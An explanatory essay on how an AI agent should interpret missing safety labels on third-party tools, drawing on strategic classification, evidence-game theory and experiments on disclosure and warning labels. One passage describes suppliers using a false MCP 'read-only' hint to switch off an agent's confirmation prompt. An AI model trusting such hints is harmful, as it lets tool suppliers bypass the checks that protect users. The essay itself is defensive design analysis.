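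Krishnaswamy and colleagues weight every mistake equally, which would be wrong for our agent. Using every tool makes 240 mistakes and using only the high-scoring tools makes 400, so an agent that only counted mistakes would use every tool. The weights in the table avoid this by treating the use of a dangerous tool as four times as bad as missing a safe one.

The method also extends to more than two outcomes, such as several levels of access to the user's files. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for cases where every supplier ranks the outcomes the same way. It also proves that the problem becomes computationally hard if suppliers' preferences differ even minimally.

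The minimum cut becomes unreliable when there are many labels. With ten labels that can each be good, bad or missing, there are 59,049 possible listings, and most will never appear in the agent's records. The method gives no guidance about a listing unless the records contain something related to it.

### Routes to acceptance

A simpler way to build a truthful rule is to offer suppliers several routes to acceptance. Each route requires a fixed set of labels, and a tool missing any of them fails that route. The agent uses any tool that passes at least one route. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is truthful and that every truthful rule can be written in this form.

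The first half holds because an extra label can help a tool pass another route but can't make it fail one it has already passed. For the second half, take any truthful rule and make one route for each possible set of labels. A tool passes a route if the original rule would accept it on those labels alone. If a tool passes any route, the original rule must also accept its full listing, because showing more labels never hurts a tool under a truthful rule.

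Suppose our assistant has two routes to accepting a tool. One requires an outside laboratory's report with good results on both deletion and leaks, and the other requires a clean audit of the source code. The assistant can't add the rule "refuse any tool with a bad leak result," because a supplier with a clean audit and a bad leak result would leave out the leak result. If leaks matter that much, the assistant has to require a good leak result on both routes.

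Krishnaswamy and colleagues learn the routes from data by hill-climbing. They choose a set of labels for each route, then adjust one route at a time, using only the cases that all the other routes reject. They repeat this until the total number of errors stops falling.

For a large number of labels, they modify logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted evidence and accepts a case if the total is high enough. With $x_i$ for the value of label $i$ and $\beta_i$ for its weight, the agent uses a tool if

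$$\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i \ge 0, \qquad x_i \ge 0,\; \beta_i \ge 0 \text{ for every label } i$$

The rule counts a missing label as $x_i = 0$. Training resets any negative weight to zero, and the values are never negative, so leaving out a label can't raise the total.

This creates a problem for labels on which a high number is bad. If a report counts a tool's known flaws from 0 to 10, the weight should be negative, so the procedure would ignore the report. Using 10 minus the number of flaws fixes this. A tool with no report then gets 0, the same as a tool with ten flaws. The agent assumes the worst about each missing label, as in the unraveling argument, but good scores on other labels can make up for it.

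### Results on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit applications from four countries. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, deleted 20% of the values at random to imitate non-strategic gaps, and simulated applicants who withheld whatever would hurt their applications. The table shows the share of correct decisions when numerical values were sorted into categories and the methods used all the available information. The ordinary method is logistic regression, with each gap filled by an average or most common value.

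| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, strategic applicants | Nonnegative weights, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Nonnegative weights lowered performance by at most three percentage points when applicants were honest, and raised it by 8 to 27 points when they weren't. The minimum cut did little better than guessing on data this detailed. Hill-climbing was the most consistent method when there were only four pieces of information per applicant.

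Applicants can't always exploit a rule that fills in missing values with an average. With four pieces of information, this method did as well as hill-climbing against strategic applicants in the Australian and Polish data, because the filled-in values happened to count against the applicant. The method fails when the average would help an applicant more than their true value.

These tests favor truthful rules in two ways. First, the simulated applicants knew the rule and responded to it perfectly, whereas real suppliers may respond more slowly or be more honest. Second, the methods learned from records in which nobody had withheld anything strategically. An agent's records come from suppliers who may already be responding to an earlier rule, a problem Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave to future work.

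The later paper *Strategic Representation* (2022) reverses the roles, so that a system withholds information and its users learn to choose well despite this. In the worst case, keeping the rule secret to prevent exploitation multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* for suppliers who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. The increase can depend on how many kinds of supplier can end up looking the same, which is three in our registry, since an unlabeled tool may have a high score, a low score or none.

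### What commitment adds

An agent commits to a rule if it announces the rule in advance and can't change it after seeing the labels. Commitment often helps because it lets people make promises and threats that they would otherwise be tempted to break. But Hart, Kremer and Perry prove in *Evidence Games* (2015, final version 2017) that, under certain conditions, commitment adds nothing when suppliers choose which verifiable evidence to show.

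In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The rest say nothing and get 50, their average value.

The dean cannot do better by promising a reward for showing bad evidence. A professor with bad evidence will show it only if that pays at least as well as silence. To separate the two groups, the dean would therefore have to pay professors worth 30 more than those worth 60, when the aim is to pay them less. The dean's best option is to pay both groups 50, as happens without a promise.

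The theorem requires that every supplier want the best possible treatment, whatever its evidence, and be able to show all the evidence it has. Suppliers must also slightly prefer telling the whole truth when hiding evidence gains them nothing. For any mix of suppliers, the agent must have a single ideal treatment, and its payoff must change smoothly and fall as the treatment moves away from that ideal in either direction. Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent, arguing that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence because courts would draw the same inferences under the best policy they could commit to in advance.

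*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several suppliers competing for the same thing, and to some cases where suppliers want opposite things. The main practical benefit for our assistant is that, when it has several tools to choose from, it can estimate each tool's safety separately, based on its supplier's evidence, and then use the one with the best estimate.

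Their explanation also shows which silent suppliers the agent could still help. Those that are worse than the silent average may have evidence, but the agent would have to reward them for showing it, and it doesn't want to. Those that are better than average would show evidence if they could, so they must lack it. A new kind of label might give them that evidence, which a promise can't do.

According to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), the outcome the agent would choose if it could commit to a rule in advance also survives when groups of suppliers coordinate what they show, at least under similar conditions.

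### Where commitment matters after all

The theorem doesn't neatly fit accept-or-refuse decisions. In *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, Jiang (2020) considers a regulator deciding whether to approve aircraft designs. Half of the designs are bad, and the manufacturers of two-thirds of the bad ones have evidence of the fault. The regulator must be at least two-thirds sure that a design is good to approve it. Rejecting every design that comes without evidence is correct only if at least a quarter of the manufacturers with evidence of a fault hide it. But if the regulator always rejects such designs, those manufacturers gain nothing by hiding the evidence. If they all showed it, 75% of the remaining designs would be good, and the regulator would want to approve them.

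The same thing can happen in our registry. Once the agent refuses unlabeled tools, suppliers with low scores gain nothing by hiding their scores, and some may start showing them again. If they all did, an audit would find that only 15% of unlabeled tools were dangerous, which is below the 20% cutoff. The agent would then have a reason to start using unlabeled tools, and the low scorers would hide again. An agent that commits to its rule gets 0.30 without relying on low scorers to hide. An equilibrium without commitment also yields 0.30, but only if at least a sixth of them hide for no gain. The agent should therefore keep refusing unlabeled tools after a reassuring audit, because the refusals produced that result.

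Commitment can also raise the agent's payoff when suppliers want different things. Hart and colleagues change their example so that professors are equally likely to have no evidence or bad evidence, and those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50 because a higher one brings unwanted duties. Without commitment, everybody stays silent and gets 45, which is 15 away from each group's value. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, professors with bad evidence show it and are paid what they are worth, while the silent ones are overpaid by 15. The dean has to commit in advance because a dean who could decide later would pay silent professors only 60, and those with bad evidence would then prefer to stay silent.

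Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, finds more generally that commitment adds nothing if suppliers have a finite number of strategies and a small change in the best rule can't make the agent's payoff jump. Hancart also gives an example in which the result of Ben-Porath and colleagues fails because suppliers' preferences differ in a more complicated way than that result allows.

Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that the earlier results assume perfectly accurate evidence and don't hold when it is imperfect. This seriously limits their use for safety labels, since even an honest laboratory sometimes passes a dangerous tool.

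Human suppliers may not behave as the theory assumes either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Evidence Games* (not the paper by Hart and colleagues), Osun and Ozbay found that commitment did have value, which they attribute to people's dislike of lying.

### How strict rules encourage lying

We have assumed so far that suppliers can hide a score but not forge one. If they can forge one, refusing unlabeled tools gives them a reason to do so. A supplier with a low score could get its tool used under the lenient rule by deleting the score, but under the strict rule it would have to forge a high one.

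Suppose all 200 low scorers forge a high score, while the suppliers of untested tools stay honest. The agent then sees 600 tools with high scores, of which 180 (30%) are dangerous. Only 15% of the 400 unlabeled tools are dangerous. The agent uses the labeled tools and refuses the unlabeled ones, so it gets −0.30 per tool, which is worse than it did under the lenient rule when low scorers hid their scores.

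The agent can't fix this with a cleverer rule if forging is free and undetectable. Any supplier can show any listing, so a truthful rule has to treat all suppliers alike. The agent can either use every tool, which yields −0.20, or refuse every tool, which yields 0.

A supplier can get around a strict default for MCP tools with a false "read-only" hint, which can switch off the confirmation prompt. The more clients adopt the default, the more a supplier gains from the false hint. Estimates of how well a stricter default would work are therefore probably too optimistic if they are based on how suppliers label their tools now.

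### Comparing the remedies

The agent or the registry can make lying harder, or make honest silence easier to recognize. The table shows the benefit of each remedy in our registry if it worked perfectly, before subtracting its cost.

| Remedy | Tools the agent uses | Payoff per tool |
|---|---|---|
| None, and anyone can forge a score | None | 0 |
| Penalties that deter all false labels | High scores | 0.30 |
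| Test reports signed by an outside laboratory | High scores | 0.30 |
| A duty to show every score | High scores and untested | 0.40 |
| Verifiable "not tested" labels | High scores and proven untested | 0.40 |
| Outside tests of every tool | High scores | 0.56 |

**Penalties** work if the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from lying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a decision-maker who checks some claims and punishes false ones. Let $p$ be the probability of catching a false label and $\Delta$ the difference to the supplier between getting away with it and getting caught. The supplier is honest if

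$$p\,\Delta \ge \min(\text{cost of honest improvement},\ \text{value of acceptance}) - \text{cost of faking}$$

Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000 to a supplier, forging a score costs $100, and fixing the tool so that it earns a high score costs $6,000. The right side is then $5,900. If a caught supplier loses only the $10,000, the agent has to catch at least 59% of false labels. Adding a $49,000 fine lowers that to 10%. If the tool can't be fixed for less than $10,000 and there is no fine, the agent has to catch 99%. This is a serious problem with anonymous suppliers, who can ignore a fine and come back under another name.

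When penalties do work, some suppliers fix their tools instead of lying about them. But checks also lead to false accusations against some honest suppliers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society is best served by the least checking that deters lying. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer the reverse.

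Unlike free evidence, penalties need a commitment to keep checking. If checks deter every supplier from lying, each check costs money and finds nothing, so the agent will be tempted to stop. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) identifies this as the main reason commitment matters when verification is costly. A registry could remove the temptation by giving an outside auditor a fixed budget for random checks.

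Third-party testing with signed reports makes forgery difficult, but if suppliers decide whether to get tested and what to show, it only restores the earlier payoff of 0.30, because low scorers can still stay silent. If every tool were tested, and a score means the same thing for every tool, about 87% of the currently untested tools would get a high score and the agent's payoff would rise to 0.56. Compared with refusing the untested tools, this gains up to 0.65 for each one, so testing them all makes sense if a test costs less than that.

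**Mandatory labels** let the agent use untested tools again, because every supplier with a low score has to show it. But if more than one in six of those suppliers breaks the rule, the agent is better off refusing unlabeled tools, as it would be without the rule. The rule can also discourage testing, as in the models of secret tests.

### Verifiable "not tested" labels

A label proving that a tool has no score would help the good suppliers described by Ben-Porath and colleagues, who stay silent only because they have nothing to show. The 400 suppliers of untested tools would attach it, but suppliers of low-scoring tools couldn't. A tool with neither a score nor this label would then almost certainly have a low score. The agent could use the tools with high scores and those proven to be untested, and refuse the rest. This rule is truthful and yields 0.40, the same yield expected from the original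 rule before suppliers exploited it.

A label saying that a tool is untested has to come from someone who would know, because a supplier with a low score can also claim that it never ran the test. For example, a registry could require all approved laboratories to report every test they start, and keep the test cases secret so that suppliers can't run the test themselves. It could then certify that no laboratory has tested a given tool. The certificate should cover earlier versions and close copies. Otherwise, a supplier with a low score could change one line of code and truthfully say that nobody has tested the new version.

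Even a perfect certificate proves only that the supplier has no test result, and the supplier may have skipped the test because it feared a bad one. If the suppliers of the 200 low-scoring tools had suspected how the test would go, they could have skipped it and received the "not tested" label. The "not tested" group would then be the same as the unlabeled group in the original example, with 220 dangerous tools among 600. The agent should stop trusting the label if more than about one in six of these suppliers can avoid the test like this.

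The label also gives suppliers with good tools less reason to test them. When the agent refuses every tool without a score, a supplier with an untested tool has an 87% chance of getting it accepted by running the test. If the agent accepts the "not tested" label, the supplier gains nothing from the test and risks having the tool refused. Refusing would be the better rule if it led more than about 38% of these suppliers to test their tools and show high scores. It therefore makes most sense to accept the label where most suppliers can't afford a test, and to refuse every tool without a score where tests are cheap.

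An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by treating tools with proof that they are untested better than tools with neither a score nor that proof, but worse than tools with high scores. Our assistant could run the proven untested tools only on a copy of the folder, with no network connection, and give high-scoring tools direct access to the files. Suppliers of good tools would then still have a reason to get them tested, and a supplier that skipped the test because it expected a low score would get only the restricted access.

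## How people misread missing labels

A supplier gains from hiding a bad result only if somebody is too optimistic about what the missing label means. People often are, in laboratory games and in real markets, and an agent's designer can test the agent for the same errors.

### The secret-number game

Jin and colleagues paid 324 people to play a game much like the 1-to-5 example of unraveling. In each of 45 rounds, a computer matched the players in anonymous pairs and showed one player in each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess was. In theory, silence should mean the number is 1.

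Senders reported 95% of their 5s, 94% of their 4s and 81% of their 3s, but only 44.5% of their 2s and 11.0% of their 1s. A 1 was therefore about four times as likely as a higher number to go unreported, and 1s made up 51% of the unreported numbers.

The receivers guessed well below 3, the average of all the numbers, so they understood that silence was bad news. But they still guessed too high.

| Version of the game | Average guess after silence | True average |
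|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback after each round, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 |

A receiver who assumed the worst and always read silence as a 1 would also have been inaccurate, guessing about 0.7 too low on average, because many senders withheld their 2s and some of their 3s as well.

Senders with a 1 gained the most from the receivers' mistake. In the version with fixed roles and no feedback, receivers guessed 1.25 on average when a sender reported a 1, and 2.24 when a sender stayed silent. Hiding a 2 made almost no difference, since receivers guessed 2.20 on average when a sender reported a 2. The senders seem to have known this. When asked afterward, they estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, and more than 85% of their decisions fitted their own estimates.

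### Why the receivers guessed too high

The receivers' beliefs about the senders were less accurate. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often senders had reported each number. In the versions without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported about 27% of their 2s, when the real figure was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. A receiver who overestimates how often senders hide middling numbers will expect a hidden number to be higher than it usually is.

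Some players guessed wrong even when the sender had reported the number, so confusion or generosity toward the sender might explain part of the error after silence. Jin and colleagues used the rounds with reported numbers to measure both. After excluding the most confused players, they estimated that 5% to 11% of guesses were random and about 4% were generous, which was far too little to explain the guesses after silence.

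When receivers faced one more silent sender for ten times the money, they fell short of the best possible payoff by about as much as before. Another 84 people made the same error when they played with numbers from 1 to 10. They guessed 3.4 on average after silence, but the true average was 2.6.

In the versions where roles changed, the same people played both. As a group, they were good at deciding when to hide a number but bad at interpreting someone else's silence, so a designer can't assume that an agent that is good at deciding what to disclose is also good at interpreting silence. Most receivers either interpreted silence nearly correctly or treated it as no evidence, so the group average of about 2.2 describes few of them.

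### Feedback that helped and feedback that didn't

In the feedback version, players learned after every round what the secret number was, whether the sender had reported it, and what the receiver had guessed. When senders stayed silent in the first 15 rounds, receivers guessed 2.19 on average, while the true average was 1.90. In the last 15 rounds, these averages were 1.50 and 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. Without feedback, the error was still between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last 15 rounds.

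After round 45, some players saw the same information summarized in a table, which showed how often all the senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Their guesses after silence didn't improve over the next five rounds.

Jin and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) had sellers offer assets to competing bidders, and found that both prices and quality unraveled for assets whose sellers stayed silent. But auction bidding has its own biases, so that result may not carry over to a single reader. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) let senders be vague as well as truthful, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from vague messages. Li and Schipper (2018) found that people who had learned to play with one set of numbers had trouble applying the lesson to another.

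Outside the laboratory, the quality of feedback varies by product. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for the crunchiness of cereal, which buyers can judge by eating it, than for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Similarly, a user can see at once that a tool has deleted the wrong folder, but may never find out that it has copied files to a stranger.

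### Salad dressings and restaurant grades

Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most American foods, manufacturers decided whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat, so unraveling was only partial. When the law made manufacturers label them all, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

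This is strong evidence that shoppers hadn't been assuming the worst, because a label that only confirmed what they already assumed wouldn't have put them off. The cost of labeling doesn't explain the gaps well, since Mathios describes disclosure in this market as cheap and credible.

But shoppers may have read the missing labels correctly. Suppose three equally popular unlabeled dressings have 6, 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A shopper who correctly expected 12 grams on average would abandon the third dressing after reading its label, and might switch to the first. Naive shoppers would have expected less than 12 grams, so the three dressings together would probably have lost sales once they were labeled. Sales of the fattiest dressings could fall in either case. The new labels may also have made people think about fat for the first time.

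The restaurants that didn't post their hygiene grades are weaker evidence, because their choices don't show what diners concluded. Bederson and colleagues (2018), whom Jin and colleagues cite on this, report evidence that some good restaurants don't post their grades either. If so, a missing grade is less alarming than the unraveling argument suggests, and diners who weren't alarmed might have been right.

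### Films that studios kept from critics

Film studios usually show new films to critics before release, but sometimes withhold one so that no reviews appear until after it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at American box offices than comparable films that critics had reviewed before release. The withheld films were mostly bad. Critics eventually ranked them about 32 percentile points below the rest in the larger sample of 1,414 films used in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013).

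If moviegoers had correctly inferred the quality of withheld films, there should have been no premium. An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films and estimated the premium at 15%, checked several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Screenings cost too much | They cost thousands of dollars, and the median film cost $35 million to make |
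| Studios don't know how good the film is | They almost always show it to test audiences first |
| Annoyed critics underrate withheld films | The premium is about the same when fans' ratings replace critics' ratings |
| Fans of these films disagree with critics | Fans and critics agree about as much as they do on other badly reviewed films |
| Some moviegoers never see any reviews | They would misjudge reviewed films too, but fans are especially disappointed by withheld ones |

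The most direct evidence of a misreading is that fans rated films withheld from critics 0.4 points lower out of 10 than similar films that critics had reviewed in advance. We would expect this if fans had bought tickets hoping for something better. The premium for withheld films was absent in Britain, in Mexico and in video rentals, where audiences usually chose after word about a film had spread. Extra advertising doesn't explain the premium, because studios spent about $10 million less on advertising a withheld film, and the 2013 analysis adjusts for advertising.

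Studios may withhold films that would have sold well despite bad reviews, which could still explain some of the premium. Brown and colleagues warn that they have no evidence that withholding a film causes the extra revenue. The opening-weekend premium also rose from about 6% in 2000–2005, which is too small to distinguish from zero, to about 35% in 2006–2009.

Studios withheld 6% of films in the first period and 18% in the second. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning to take advantage of moviegoers' limited reasoning. Similarly, if an agent is too quick to assume that a missing label is harmless, suppliers may notice and leave labels out more often.

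### Headlines without a warning

A missing warning label is supposed to reassure readers, but it can reassure them too much. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the unmarked ones look more accurate.

In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and the others saw six of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The effect on unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself. When the researchers asked some of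 those who had seen warnings what an unmarked headline meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified it.

In the second experiment, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, was more conspicuous this time. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

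The warnings still did more good than harm. Each participant saw 16 false headlines and would have shared about 4.8 of them without stamps, compared with 3.4 when 12 had a stamp. If the two effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased the sharing of false news. (In practice, the effect on unmarked headlines should shrink if readers know that fact-checkers cover very little.)

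Pennycook and colleagues also found a way to remove the extra trust in unmarked headlines. A third group saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines as well, so an unmarked headline could only be one that nobody had checked. This group was slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than people who saw no stamps at all.

### When trusting a blank is correct

Readers can be right to trust a headline more when it is unmarked. Pennycook and colleagues prove that if fact-checkers mark only false headlines, a reader who follows Bayes' rule will always trust the unmarked ones at least slightly more. In their second experiment, half of the 32 headlines were false, but only four of the 20 unmarked ones were. A participant who had no other way to tell true headlines from false ones should have lowered their estimate of the probability that an unmarked headline was false from 50%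 to 20%.

If anything, participants in the first experiment may have reacted too little to missing warnings. Half of the false headlines had warnings, so a missing warning doubled the odds that a headline was true. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a false headline's rating should have risen from 0.220 when no headlines had warnings to 0.36 when only other headlines had them. It rose only to 0.229. But nobody had told these participants what share of false headlines had warnings, so they couldn't have done this calculation.

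Inferring that an unmarked headline is more likely to be true can be correct and still do harm. It improves readers' judgment across all unmarked headlines, most of which are true, but it also makes them more likely to believe the false ones that fact-checkers missed.

An agent should infer more from a missing warning when a larger share of dangerous items have warnings. In the first example, 80 of the 100 dangerous tools had a warning, so an unmarked tool had a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. If only five had one, the chance would be 9.5%, barely below the 10% the agent started with. An agent that treats every unmarked item as safe is assuming that somebody has checked nearly everything.

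### Images without an AI label

Labels on AI-generated images have a similar effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the pictured events had really happened. Six of the pictures were AI-generated or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

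Both labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabeled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about one-fifth as much. Most of this rise may have been beneficial, because it was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for unlabeled AI pictures. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to be confident that the effects on these two groups of pictures differ.

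A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found a similar effect in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labeling only some of the AI-generated images made the unlabeled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in labeled posts, even when the claims were true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which it was clearly an error to trust a claim because its post had no AI label. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones. Each half contained six true claims and six false ones, so neither the presence nor the absence of an AI label was evidence of whether a claim was true. The likelihood ratio of omission was therefore exactly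 1.

Participants who saw labels acted as if the ratio were below 1. They believed more of the false claims that came with unlabeled human-made images, and fewer of the true claims that came with AI images. The labels helped them reject false claims with AI images, but only slightly. Overall, they were a little worse than people who saw no labels at telling true claims from false ones. Another group relied on the labels even though a third of the posts were labeled wrongly. The effect may be specific to images, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for AI labels on headlines.

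The error is worse when deceivers can avoid the label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that most social media platforms leave it to users to disclose AI images. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 images are honest photographs, 300 are harmless AI images and 100 are deceptive AI images. If the makers of harmless AI images all label them and the deceivers never do, 700 images have no label. An unlabeled image is then less likely than average to be AI-generated (14% instead of 40%) but more likely to be deceptive (14% instead of 10%), so a reader would be wrong to take the missing label as a sign of honesty.

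### Checking an agent for the same errors

A designer can find out whether an agent reads silence too kindly by comparing its predictions with an audit. The agent should record its estimate for each unlabeled item before anyone inspects a random sample of them. A simple score for the result is

$$n = \frac{\text{audited danger} - \text{predicted danger}}{\text{audited danger} - \text{overall danger}}$$

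where the first two terms are averages over the unlabeled items in the sample, and overall danger is the rate among all items, labeled or not. The score applies where unlabeled items are more dangerous than average. It is 0 if the agent reads silence correctly, 1 if it ignores silence, and negative if it is too suspicious. The same formula works for the secret numbers. Receivers without feedback scored 0.40, and those with feedback scored 0.02 over the last 15 rounds. Someone who always guessed 1 in the version with fixed roles would have scored about −0.6.

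In the registry with 600 unlabeled tools, the audit put the share of dangerous tools at 20% among the unlabeled ones and 14% overall. An agent that predicted 17% for the unlabeled tools would score 0.5. An agent that assumed they were as safe as labeled tools would predict 5% and score 2.5. That is worse than ignoring the missing label, because the agent takes a missing label as evidence of safety.

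The score is unreliable when the audit is small. Sixty inspections gave an interval of 12% to 32%, which doesn't rule out a prediction of 14%. The auditor would need about 170 inspections to reduce the margin of error to six points.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In the earlier example, unlabeled tools were dangerous 10% of the time if the supplier never labeled anything and 69% of the time if it usually did. An agent that predicted 16% for every unlabeled tool would be right on average but wrong about both kinds of supplier, so the designer should calculate the score separately for each kind.

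Feedback should come item by item, as it did in the version of the game where receivers improved. After each inspection, the agent's records should show its estimate next to what the inspector found. The designer has to include some tools the agent refused in these inspections, because an agent that learns only from the tools it uses will never discover that it was too suspicious of the others. Someone also has to look for harm that users wouldn't notice, such as leaked files. The table of averages that failed to help human players may be more useful to a program, which can put the figures into Bayes' rule.

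Before any audit, the designer can tell the agent how often the human senders reported each number in the secret-number game, then have it play the receiver. When the sender stays silent, the correct average is about 1.7 or 1.8. An agent that answers 3 is ignoring the silence, and one that answers 1 may be repeating the textbook result without using the figures.

To test how an agent treats missing warnings, the designer can tell it what share of dangerous items carry one, and vary that share. The agent should trust unmarked items much more when the share is 80% than when it is 5%. The designer can also show the agent pairs of listings that differ only in a label unrelated to danger, such as an icon. If its estimate of the danger changes much, it is making the same mistake as the people who took a missing AI label as a sign that a claim was true. A registry can prevent some of these errors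 by marking the tools it has checked and found safe, so that a blank means only that nobody has checked.
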